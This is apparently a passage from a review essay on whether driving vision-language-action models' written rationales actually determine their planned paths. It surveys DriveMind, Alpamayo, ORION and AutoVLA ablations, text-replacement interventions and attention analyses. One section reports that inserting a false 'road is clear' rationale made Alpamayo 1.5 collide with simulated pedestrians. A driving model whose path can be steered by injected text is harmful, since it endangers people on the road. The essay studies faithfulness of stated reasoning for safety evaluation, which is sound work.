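On nuScenes, naming a behaviour first nearly halved the error, but giving the model answers to earlier questions increased it. On Waymo, the graph version did best, and its accuracy on the speed category rose from 43.90% to 54.29%. Its path improved by only 13 centimetres, though, and the large advantage of naming a behaviour first almost disappeared. Reasoning about objects may help more when the images are unfamiliar, but a difference of this size on 1,000 frames is weak evidence for that.

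Sima and colleagues also tested nine sets of questions on nuScenes and attribute the performance gain to the questions about prediction and planning. Accuracy was 54% to 55% with perception answers alone and at most 58.95% with prediction and planning answers added. The version with no earlier answers was more accurate than all nine, at 61.45%. One possible cause is that mistakes in the earlier answers carried over into the decision, which would mean that the text did influence the behaviour but made it worse. Sima and colleagues did not test this.

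They deliberately left the car's own speed and motion out of the model's input. They note that including them can greatly improve open-loop results, but that the improvement may not carry over to real driving. A later study focused its experiments on this input.

### The DriveMind models

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, asked whether the rationale causes the plan or merely accompanies it. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples covering 61 types of driving scenario, from nuPlan, a collection of real drives with detailed annotations. To keep common scenarios from dominating, they sampled each type in proportion to the square root of its size, so a type with nine times as many recordings as another contributes only three times as many samples.

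Each sample has current images from eight cameras and three written inputs, which Song and colleagues call textual priors: the car's motion over the past three seconds, its current state (including the speed limit of its lane) and a navigation target a short distance ahead. The model first writes a long rationale that covers lanes, lights, signs, weather and nearby road users and ends with a "macro driving decision". It then writes a path for the next three seconds.

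GPT-4.1 wrote the training rationales with the recorded path in its prompt and an instruction to write as if it were predicting. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of them and sent back two. That is far below the rate of fabrication that Huang and colleagues found in text written with access to the path. But GPT-4.1 also received the true object positions and traffic light states, so it had less to invent. One of the reviewers' three criteria was also agreement with the recorded path, which text written from that path will easily meet.

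Song and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on versions of the dataset with different parts removed. They tested each model on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types, in both open and closed loop. The table gives the scores out of 100 at the three-second horizon.

| Model | Writes a rationale | Images | Written inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
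|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | Yes | Yes | All | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Plan | No | Yes | All | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Plan_NoV | No | No | All | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| CoT_NoHis | Yes | Yes | No past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| CoT_NoHis_Ego | Yes | Yes | Navigation only | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| CoT_NoPri | Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| Base (no driving training) | – | Yes | All | 31.50 | 36.99 |

The model with a rationale, the model without one, and a model with neither a rationale nor images all scored within a quarter of a point of each other in closed loop. Two other systems showed the same pattern. The version of LLaVA-1.6, another general model, with images and text scored 91.32 in closed loop, and the version with neither scored 92.87. *OmniDrive*'s model, which Song and colleagues trained on the rationales split into separate tasks, scored 92.47.

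Collision ratios differed slightly more, but differences this small are probably noise, and Song and colleagues' tables have no error bars. The ratio was 2.15% for the model with text and images, 2.55% without text and 2.45% without either, which might suggest a small safety benefit. The order reversed with LLaVA, where the ratio was 3.05% with both and 2.09% with neither.

### The shortcut through ego history

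A model without images can plan well because a car's recent motion largely determines where it will be three seconds later. In one DriveMind sample, the car is moving forward at 3.71 metres per second. Its sideways velocity, with positive values to the left, was −1.27 three seconds ago, then −0.85 and −0.45, and is now −0.10, so the car is curving left. If the forward speed stays constant and the sideways velocity keeps rising by 0.35 each second, the car will be 11.1 metres ahead and 1.3 metres to the left after three seconds. The recorded driver was 9.8 metres ahead and 1.9 metres to the left. This simple calculation, which uses no image or reasoning, is therefore off by 1.4 metres.

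This counts as a success under the open-loop score, which consists of pass-or-fail checks. At three seconds, a plan counts as a miss only if some point lies more than 6 metres from the recorded path. The same effect appears on nuScenes, where Hwang and colleagues reported an average error of 0.32 metres for EMMA and 0.35 metres for Ego-MLP, a small network that uses the car's own motion and no images.

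Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that a model scores well by using a pattern that happens to work on the test data. Song and colleagues argue that the same shortcut displaced reasoning in their models. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. In the abstract, they write that "the training-yielded reasoning is an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator". In the introduction, they write that planning "predominantly relies on textual priors", such as the car's state and past motion, and takes little account of the images or the rationale.

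The abstract's wording is stricter. Taken literally, it means that *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) = *p*(*a* | *x*), so no change to the rationale would change the path. The introduction's wording allows the text some influence, as long as the written inputs have much more. Song and colleagues also present the problem as fundamental to current training, which experiments on a few models cannot establish.

### Why the scores alone do not prove decoupling

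The low scores of the models without written inputs are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing those inputs removes the car's speed, which a still image does not show. Cars moving at 5 and 10 metres per second may receive almost the same images, but after three seconds at constant speed they will have travelled 15 and 30 metres. Any planner needs the speed, so even one that reasons carefully and follows its own text should do worse without it. Song and colleagues call the drop a catastrophic collapse, which describes the open-loop score better than the closed-loop score. In closed-loop testing, the model with no written inputs still scored 79.19, more than twice the score of the base model without driving training.

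Song and colleagues also left out the most informative comparison. They trained a model with images and reasoning text but without the written inputs, and did not train a matching model without the reasoning text. If the reasoning text helps only when the shortcut is unavailable, comparing these two models would show that benefit.

The success of the model without images suggests that the text could add little on this benchmark. Most manoeuvres that a driver will carry out within the three-second horizon have already begun. The closed-loop simulation is also non-reactive, so other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The gap in traffic that the human driver occupied therefore stays open, and a car that continues its recent motion will often remain inside it.

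Some of the reasons given in a rationale hardly affect the closed-loop score. The score is zero if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of scores for direction of travel, time to collision, speed limit, progress along the recorded route and comfort. None of these measures whether the car obeys traffic lights. Running a red light lowers the score only if the car hits or nearly hits someone, so a model that reads the light correctly and acts on it scores little better than one that doesn't.

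Song and colleagues tested whether the result holds in harder scenarios. In the hard group, which includes turns and lane changes, the model with text and images scored 88.56 in closed loop and the one with neither scored 88.84. In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the scores were 95.27 and 95.06. They conclude that the models ignore the images even in complex scenes, but the hard scenarios have the same short horizon and the same replayed traffic. A car that is already waiting for the pedestrian can also score well by staying still.

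Song and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In their discussion, they attribute the high scores to weaknesses in the evaluation and therefore consider the models' performance superficial. The same weaknesses explain why training would not make the models depend on the text. If past motion predicts the recorded path almost completely, the network can reach a low training error without using the rationale. Recordings with more sudden changes could lead to a different result.

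EMMA's gain of 6.7% and DriveMind's gain of zero are therefore compatible. EMMA had almost 500 times as much training data, and its five-second horizon left more uncertainty for the text to reduce. But coarse scoring does not fully explain DriveMind's null result, because the model's ADE at three seconds was 0.33 metres both with and without the text.

### Reinforcement learning and separate training stages

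Song and colleagues tried to create the missing link between the reasoning and the path with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their reward measured the accuracy of positions and velocities, plus the format of the answer. The closed-loop score of the model that already wrote rationales fell slightly, from 92.38 to 91.74. Since the reward depended on the format of the reasoning but not on its content or its fit with the path, it did little to encourage a connection between the two.

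They also applied GRPO directly to the base model without written inputs. The resulting model did worse than the untrained base model on collisions and open-loop score (27.84 against 31.50), but its closed-loop score was well above the base model's (55.44 against 36.99). They say its performance fell well below the base model's, which is true of the first two measures but not of the closed-loop score.

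A further experiment rewarded rationales for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that were present. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them on average, but their paths remained highly sensitive to false velocity data, so better grounding did not make the paths depend on the rationales. Training the model first to write rationales and then to plan from its own rationales didn't help either. That model scored 91.45 in closed loop with the written inputs and 74.62 without them.

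### Replacing the decision

The current version of the paper also includes a text intervention, which comes much closer to directly testing whether the path depends on the text. Song and colleagues let the model write its rationale, replaced the macro driving decision with an incompatible one from a different scenario, and then let the model generate the path. They kept the images and written inputs the same. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39, and the closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 92.17.

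If the path had followed the false decisions, many plans should have failed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes smoothly to a stop over three seconds ends up 15 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed, well over the 6-metre limit. The near-identical scores are good evidence that this model's path rarely followed its stated decision.

These results don't show that the text had no effect. Song and colleagues report driving scores but not how far each plan moved, so smaller shifts would go unnoticed. A car moving at 3 metres per second that brakes to a stop over three seconds ends up only 4.5 metres short, which the open-loop score does not count as a miss. The closed-loop score would fall if the car kept stopping and lost progress, but in scenes where the car is slow or stationary, any decision makes little difference. The rest of the rationale, including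 its descriptions of lanes and road users, also remained in place, and the path could have depended on those descriptions.

Manalu and colleagues describe this study as a set of training-time ablations that do not edit the reasoning of a fixed model. That is accurate for the scores with and without text, but not for the replaced-decision test in the current version. They probably used an earlier version, since the current one cites work from March 2026. Their objection still applies to the ablations, which cannot show whether one model's path depends on the content of its text.

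Song and colleagues changed the images in the same way. Replacing the scene with a contradictory one left the closed-loop score at 92.27, while cropping the images and adding noise reduced it to 90.79. The lower score with damaged images fits a model that is sensitive to image quality but makes little use of their content.

### Attention shares

Song and colleagues also measured how the GRPO-trained model with rationales divided its attention among the parts of its input and output. When the model generated the path, the written inputs received 26.97% of the attention in the final layer, the rationale 19.37% and the images 1.82%. When it wrote the rationale, the images received 11.52% in that layer.

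Song and colleagues found that the rationale received more attention than the written inputs in the shallow layers (17.11% against 11.52%) and the middle layers (21.12% against 17.93%). In the final layer, about half of the attention went to other text. These figures are less one-sided than the paper's conclusion that the planner relies almost exclusively on the written inputs.

As with Alpamayo-R1's action expert, large weights on the text would not prove that the path depends on its meaning. Small weights don't rule out a strong effect either, since one digit of the speed can change the whole path. The total weight on a long rationale also partly reflects its length, because it is summed over many tokens. The replaced-decision test is better evidence because it shows what happens when the text is changed.

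### Changing the car's reported motion

Song and colleagues propose two tests that need no training, which they call causal probes. In one, they add a small sideways velocity to the car's reported state and leave the images alone. They then compare how far the end of the path moves with how far the false velocity alone would carry the car:

ratio = distance moved / (*δ* × *v* × *T*),

where *v* is the car's speed, *T* the three-second horizon and *δ* the size of the change as a fraction of the speed. At 10 metres per second and *δ* = 0.1, the false velocity would carry the car 3 metres sideways. A ratio of 1 means that the path moved exactly that far.

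Over 300 scenarios, the GRPO-trained model's endpoint moved by an average of 0.55 metres at *δ* = 0.02 and 5.89 metres at *δ* = 0.1. The ratio of this shift to the shift that the false velocity would explain averaged 1.00 and 2.17, respectively. Slow cars can inflate the average ratio. At 0.5 metres per second, the expected shift is only 15 centimetres, so a shift of 30 centimetres gives a ratio of 2.

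The velocity probe shows that the model relies heavily on the car's reported motion, but it provides little evidence about whether the text affects the model's actions. The images don't contain the speed, so even a planner that took its manoeuvre from the rationale would need the reported velocity to calculate distances.

The history-inversion probe is more informative. Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions, so that a movement from the left became one from the right, but kept the current state and images the same. The planned manoeuvres reversed direction. When they inspected the GRPO-trained model's outputs by hand, the text and the path contradicted each other in every tested sample. For example, a correct argument for a left turn was followed by a path that turned right. They do not report the number of samples.

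The rationale therefore followed the images while the path followed the history, as in the history-driven model at the red light. If the path had depended mainly on the stated manoeuvre, it would have kept turning left. The mirrored history creates a conflict that never occurs in training, and it may exaggerate how often text and path diverge in normal driving. But the test still shows that a correct rationale did not keep the path correct when the motion data was wrong, as could happen with a faulty sensor.

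Song and colleagues also applied the velocity probe to GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, without training it to drive. At *δ* = 0.1, the endpoint of its path moved by 2.55 metres on average, with a ratio of 1.35. It correctly described the car as moving straight along its lane, but its path followed the false velocity. They take this as evidence that larger models have the same disconnect. However, they did not replace GPT-4o's rationale, so the test measures its reliance on the reported velocity, not whether its path depends on its text. They also acknowledge that they have not fine-tuned larger models, such as those with 32 billion parameters or more.

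## Replacing the text while the scene stays the same

Song and colleagues replaced DriveMind's decisions and its driving scores barely changed, but a score can stay the same while the plan changes. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the plan itself changed, using driving VLAs published by other groups. Manalu and colleagues edited the rationales of four models on recordings of real drives. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, replaced the rationales of three models in the CARLA simulator and in some tests let the car follow the new plans.

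Both groups tested Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is weakly coupled to behaviour in the models they tested, but Nguyen and colleagues at Uber call Alpamayo 1.5's text "strongly causal".

### How an experimenter replaces the text

Replacing the reasoning text works differently in each architecture. In AutoVLA, the new words replace the old ones in the sequence that the model continues with movement tokens. ORION answers three questions, about the scene, the important objects and the right action, before a final planning round. Nguyen and colleagues replaced those answers just before that round. In Alpamayo, the action expert receives stored vectors, so the experimenters ran the language model over the new text one token at a time to compute new vectors. The images stay in context during this step. The test therefore shows the effect of changing the words while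 the model can still use everything in the images to plan the path.

Some driving VLAs do not allow such a test. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive because its planning component does not use the reasoning output, Impromptu VLA because it fills in a fixed planning template, and AutoDrive-R2 because it writes coordinates in free text without stating the decision separately.

Replacing text can change the path for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning, so both groups used controls. For example, the software might add a stray marker, split words into tokens differently or start flow matching from different random noise. To rule this out, an experimenter re-inserts the model's own text and checks that the path stays the same. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with Alpamayo, the stored vectors and the path were identical to the originals. ORION's path differed by less than 2 millimetres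 at three seconds, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor.

A paraphrase control replaces the rationale with a sentence of the same meaning. If "Reduce speed because the light is red" changes the path as much as "The light is green, keep going", the model has reacted to the change of wording. Filler text, such as a row of full stops of the same length as the original, tests whether the path depends on meaningful text.

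Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. They call a model mechanistically faithful if replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" always produces a right turn, and the images cannot restore the original manoeuvre by another route. No model discussed here meets this standard. The interventions measure how far the plan moves towards the new text while the images and ego history pull it back, which is a weaker property.

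### Five edits to four models

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM. They also tested AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 real driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset. They ran each test with three random seeds and compared plans only within the same scene and seed. They made five kinds of edit to the reasoning text.

| Edit | Change to the rationale | Example |
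|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the text | "Resume speed" at a toll gate becomes an empty string |
| Filler | Replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length | "Keep lane" becomes a row of full stops |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision | Nudging left around a truck becomes nudging right |
| Negate | A fixed template reverses the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes proceeding on a clear road |
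| Swap | Insert a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating behind another car |

The language model Llama-3.1-8B wrote the paraphrases and the mistakes. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, sorted each decision by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed, accelerate) and direction (left, straight, right) so that the researchers could check that an edit had changed the decision.

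For a scene *s* and an edit *T*, they measure the distance *D* between the plan after the edit and the plan from the model's own re-inserted text:

*d*_T(*s*) = *D*(*a*_T(*s*), *a*_self(*s*)).

They then subtract the distance that a paraphrase causes in the same scene:

Δ_T(*s*) = *d*_T(*s*) − *d*_paraphrase(*s*).

Suppose a car approaching a red light plans to be 5, 8 and 9 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. Paraphrasing the reasoning text changes these positions to 5, 8.2 and 9.4 metres, an ADE of 0.2 metres from the original plan. Changing the text to "the light is green" gives 5.3, 8.9 and 11.1 metres, an ADE of 1.1 metres. The corrected effect is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 metres. If the model fully followed the false text and drove on at 6 metres per second, the ADE would be 4.7 metres.

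To give each model its own scale, Manalu and colleagues also blanked the camera images and measured how far the plan moved. The table shows the corrected effects as ADE in metres, with the blanking response in the last column.

| Dataset and model | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, AutoVLA | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
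| DriveLM, ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| PhysicalAI-AV, AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| PhysicalAI-AV, Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| PhysicalAI-AV, Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's and ORION's plans changed mainly when the reasoning text was deleted or replaced with filler. On average, these edits moved the plans by 15.65% of the blanking response, while the three edits that changed the decision moved them by 3.26%. The negative value for ORION means a reversed decision moved its plan slightly less than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so the result does not depend on one set of scenes.

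This comparison probably makes AutoVLA and ORION look less sensitive to meaning than they are. Manalu and colleagues changed only the part of AutoVLA's rationale that gives the reason for the action, and only the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION's. The rest of the text still fitted the original plan and could have kept the path from changing. Deletion and filler seem to have affected more of the text. AutoVLA also responded to one change of meaning, as the rewritten mistakes moved its plan by 8% of the blanking response on DriveLM and 10% on PhysicalAI-AV.

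The rewritten mistakes moved Alpamayo-R1's plan 15% as much as blanking the text did, but the swapped and negated decisions moved it about 2% and 3% as much. All three edits change the decision, so a model that followed the stated decision should have responded to all of them. The rewritten mistakes stay closest to the original sentence, and Alpamayo-R1 may respond less to text that poorly fits the scene or its usual format.

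Alpamayo 1.5 responded to every change of meaning, at 14% to 19% of the size of its response to blanking. Deleting its text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. Both results make sense if the rationale usually repeats what the images already imply. In that case, removing it would have little effect, and the text would affect the plan only when it conflicts with the scene.

### What a fifth of the blanking response means

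Manalu and colleagues treat 19% as a small effect, but it is measured relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which is large. Blanking removes the lanes, the kerb and every other road user, so even a planner that always took its manoeuvre from the text would plan a very different path. The 19% therefore does not mean that the text determines a fifth of the path.

A better comparison would be how far the plan would have moved if the model had fully obeyed the new text, which depends on the edit. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, over Alpamayo's horizon of 6.4 seconds, braking evenly to a stop instead of driving on changes the plan by an ADE of about 11 metres, whereas nudging right instead of left changes it by perhaps a metre. If all the edits were of the stop-or-go kind, Alpamayo 1.5's average of 0.64 metres could come from a slight shift in every scene, or from full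 obedience in one scene out of 17 and no change in the rest. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, though they would matter very differently to a safety engineer.

The paraphrase correction can also understate the effect of meaning. If rewording moves the endpoint 1 metre forward and the false meaning moves it 1 metre sideways, the new endpoint is √2 ≈ 1.4 metres from the old one, and subtracting the paraphrase effect leaves only 0.4 metres. The correction is still necessary, because without it a model that reacted to any rewording would seem to depend on meaning.

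ADE measures how far the plans moved but not in which direction, so the results also do not show that the plans moved the way the new text required. An edit from "stop" to "proceed" could in principle make the car brake harder and still produce a large effect.

### Removing the object that the text mentions

Manalu and colleagues also left the text alone and edited the camera images. For each scene, they identified the object named in the model's rationale as the reason for its action, such as a stopped truck. An object detector located it, a segmentation model traced its outline through the video frames, and people corrected the outlines. They then removed the object with ObjectClear, an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal the missing object. Five annotators had rated three removal tools on a five-point scale, and ObjectClear averaged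 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others.

The researchers discarded edits that still showed traces of the removed object, leaving 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then generated a new rationale and path. None of the new rationales cited the removed object as present or relevant to the action. This is good evidence that these models take the objects in their text from the images.

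The paths did not always follow the new rationales. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues support this finding with examples but do not report how often this happens.

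The ego history may explain some of these cases. The researchers kept it unchanged from the original drive, when the truck was there. If the driver had already begun to steer around the truck, the history still contained that movement after the truck disappeared from the images. A path that continued the movement would contradict the new text for the same reason as in DriveMind's history-inversion probe.

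### Stated and actual direction

Manalu and colleagues checked whether the path in unedited scenes went in the direction the model had written. For every rationale with a decision to move left or right, they recorded the side on which the path ended.

AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. On DriveLM, the median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. The median endpoints were 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.27 for Alpamayo-R1. ORION stated a direction too rarely to score.

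The 7-metre gap suggests that many of AutoVLA's decisions were turns at junctions, which are easy to recognise from the endpoint. Alpamayo's examples are mostly small nudges within a lane, for which the measure can mislead. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that follows its lane for 64 metres ends up 64² / (2 × 1,000) ≈ 2 metres to the right. If it nudges half a metre left within the lane, it ends up 1.5 metres to the right, and the check counts a contradiction even though it did nudge left.

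Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took more account of the scene in *Drive the Thoughts* and found better agreement between text and path. They examined 100 rationales from Alpamayo 1.5 that they had judged to be grounded, safe and coherent, and the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74. Their scenes were simulations reconstructed from real drives, and they included decisions about speed as well as direction. The 74% and the 46% therefore measure different things. The 46% probably overstates how often Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts itself, but a 26% rate of disagreement is still high for text that is meant to explain the path.

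AutoVLA's high agreement may come from its driving instruction, since an instruction to turn left can lead it both to write about a left turn and to plan one.

### Alignment scores in a simulator

Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement and dependence separately for ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They built CARLA scenes with no other traffic and exactly one important feature, either a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. They ran each scene three times per model. Three language models labelled the rationales by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with those of a human annotator on 200 samples.

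Their alignment score compares the stated speed decision with the target speed that the control software derives from the path. Because phrases such as "maintain speed" are ambiguous, they convert the decision and the target speed to sets of plausible actions and count a match if the sets overlap. For a car moving at 3 metres per second, "maintain speed" becomes {accelerate}, because a car that slow is still building up speed. A target of 3.1 metres per second becomes {maintain, accelerate}, which matches, while a target of 2.9 becomes {maintain, decelerate}, which does not. They average the result over each metre of road, so that ten seconds at a red light don't outweigh the approach to it.

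ORION aligned best, scoring between 74% and 100% in every scene and at every distance. Alpamayo 1.5's score fell to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane, and Alpamayo-R1's fell to 40% close to a crossing pedestrian.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores to timing. The Alpamayo models brake early and are already moving slowly while still writing that the car should slow down. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, the models' target speed counted as "maintain" in all but one case, whatever they had written. The measure may account for part of the low scores, because Alpamayo's plans pass through different control software from ORION's.

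ORION's text was nevertheless the least accurate. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, it invented objects or events in 72% of cases at long range and 50% at close range, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. When it mentioned a red light at close range, it gave the correct colour only 54% of the time. Its three answers contradicted each other in 14.3% of 126 inspected outputs, while the rate for Alpamayo was below 0.2%. A developer who chose between these models by alignment score would have picked the one whose text matched the scene least.

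### Real sentences, shuffled words and one repeated word

In a scene with an empty urban road and a green light, Nguyen and colleagues then replaced ORION's answers with their own texts. Some called for a stop because of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, and one called for acceleration. They also took a text that ORION had written when the car was braking and inserted it at every step. That text mentions a stationary car 30 metres ahead that may affect the braking distance, but it also describes the road as clear, and its decision is to keep the current speed and stay in the lane. The table shows how the inserted texts changed the planned distance at three seconds and the car's average speed when it followed the new plans.

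| Inserted text | Change in planned distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 0.00 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Accelerate, no immediate obstacles | +0.17 m | 6.35 m/s |
| Text from a moment of braking | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
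| "depicts" 3 times in each answer | +0.23 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "depicts" 100 times in each answer | −1.22 m | 4.17 m/s |
| "depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |

Texts that called for a stop made the car go faster. Shuffling the words of the braking text destroyed its meaning but left its effect almost unchanged. The researchers also tried repeating the word "depicts", which ORION used in every rationale on this route. Repeating it 150 times slowed the car more than any sentence did, and on a second, suburban route it shortened the plan by 5.32 metres. Changing the generic scene description in the braking text often had a larger effect than changing the objects or the decision.

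Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's text clearly affects its path, by up to several metres, but that the effect does not follow from the text's meaning. They call the text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the action without causing it, which is not quite right because the text does change the path. The planning token that connects ORION's language model to its planner seems to respond to word choice and length. Manalu and colleagues' results agree with this, since they also found that ORION reacted more to missing text than to false text.

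### Invented obstacles

In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that the plan changed in the direction the inserted text implied. On the empty urban road, they inserted a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in the lane, stopping for a stationary car, or accelerating because the road was clear. The planned position at two seconds was 0.35 metres further back with the pedestrian sentence, 0.39 metres further back with the car sentence and 0.08 metres further ahead with the clear-road sentence. The suburban route gave similar results.

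These changes accumulated when the car followed the plans. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 14.9 metres behind its normal run when the text mentioned an invented pedestrian, and 20.1 metres behind, about a third of the route, when it mentioned an invented stationary car. The sentence about a clear road made no reliable difference, probably because the road was already empty.

On the suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped in all four normal runs after writing about speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers inserted the sentence about a clear road, it finished the route every time. The model's false statements were probably keeping the car stationary in the normal runs.

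Alpamayo-R1 responded more weakly than Alpamayo 1.5. Its planned position changed by −0.04 metres for the pedestrian, −0.07 for the car and +0.05 for the clear road. Nguyen and colleagues describe these effects as three to five times weaker, though their urban figures give ratios of about 8, 6 and 1.6.

Manalu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which they say Alpamayo 1.5 went through and the published Alpamayo-R1 model did not. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward for the quality of the reasoning, its agreement with the action and the quality of the path. Manalu and colleagues say the two models are otherwise the same, but Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to reinforcement learning.

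### A real obstacle and a clear road in the text

In the most serious test, Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted a sentence saying the road was clear and calling for acceleration. They repeated the sentence at every step, so Alpamayo 1.5 could not correct it. They ran four trials for each of three obstacles. With its own text, the model stopped every time.

| Obstacle | Collisions with the false text |
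|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The model received the same images in both conditions, so the text determined whether the car stopped or hit the pedestrian. No one would have expected this from the small ADE effects on real recordings or from the alignment scores.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to visual salience. In their account, text overrides the images when an obstacle takes up little of the view and has no effect when the obstacle dominates it. The trials support this only loosely. Results for the two pedestrian positions differ by a single collision, and cars differ from pedestrians in more than size, for example in how often they appeared in the vehicle's lane in the training data. The researchers did not vary size and distance systematically.

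### Why the studies describe Alpamayo 1.5 differently

By a rough estimate, the effects measured in the two studies are within a factor of about two of each other, which is closer than their descriptions suggest. Nguyen and colleagues found that a false obstacle shortened a single plan by about 0.37 metres at two seconds. If this came from a constant extra deceleration *b*, then ½ × *b* × 2² = 0.37, so *b* is about 0.185 metres per second squared. The same deceleration over Alpamayo's full 6.4 seconds would move the endpoint back by 3.8 metres, with an ADE of 1.3 metres. Manalu and colleagues found an endpoint shift of about 2 metres and an ADE of about 0.6 metres, after subtracting the paraphrase effect.

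The findings sound opposite partly because the groups measured the effect differently. Manalu and colleagues divide it by the response to blanked cameras, which makes it look small. Nguyen and colleagues report a standardised effect size of about −1, which compares the average shift with its variation from step to step. A shift of 0.35 metres can be large by that standard because it varies so little. It is still far from an emergency stop, since a car braking at 2 metres per second squared would, after two seconds, be 4 metres short of where it would have been at constant speed.

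CARLA's computer graphics are also unfamiliar to the Alpamayo models, which NVIDIA trained on real roads. Text can have more influence when the images provide weak evidence, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. They expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads because they attribute that direction to the architecture. This is less certain than they suggest, since ORION's architecture also connects text to path and produced effects in the wrong direction. Manalu and colleagues confirm on real footage that false text changes Alpamayo 1.5's plan, but ADE doesn't measure the direction of the change.

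Ego history probably explains much of the remaining gap. In Manalu and colleagues' test, the history always came from the recording, so false text about stopping contradicted a history of normal driving. In Nguyen and colleagues' closed-loop test, the car slowed a little, and after 1.6 seconds, the length of the history, the whole history showed a slowing car, so both history and text favoured braking. This would explain how a change of 0.39 metres in one plan grew to 20 metres on the road. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, inserted rationales into Alpamayo 1.5 in a single scene and likewise found the path nearly unchanged whenever the model had images or ego history.

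Alpamayo 1.5's path therefore depends on the meaning of its text, and the size of the effect depends heavily on what other information the model has. The effect is usually modest in a single plan from a real scene. When false text persists and the images are weak, the text can determine whether the car stops.

### Agreement without dependence, and dependence without agreement

The two studies together show that consistency and dependence can each occur without the other.

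| Model | Does the path match the text? | Does the path follow a change of meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Yes, in 187 of 202 scenes with a stated direction | Weakly, and less than it reacts to missing text |
| ORION | Yes, 74% to 100% alignment | No, a text about a pedestrian made the car faster |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not, 71 of 155 stated directions and 13% to 100% alignment | Yes, in the simulator; on real recordings it moves by 14% to 19% of the blanking response |

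ORION resembles the hypothetical image-driven model. Its text and path agree because both respond to the same scene, and they stop agreeing when someone changes the text.

Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to understand, because a path that depends completely on the text should also match it. Foutter and colleagues show that a mechanistically faithful model always produces consistent text and action, but that a model with consistent text and action is not necessarily mechanistically faithful. If the path depends only partly on the text, the images and the ego history can outweigh the text. Suppose that they would move the car 0.8 metres to the right, and the words "nudge left" move it 0.3 metres to the left. The car ends up 0.5 metres to the right, so the text has changed the path, but the path still contradicts it.

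Developers therefore cannot use a log's consistency as evidence for or against the claim that the car's actions depend on the text. A car that ignores false text may also be safer than one that follows it.

### When only the text sets the goal

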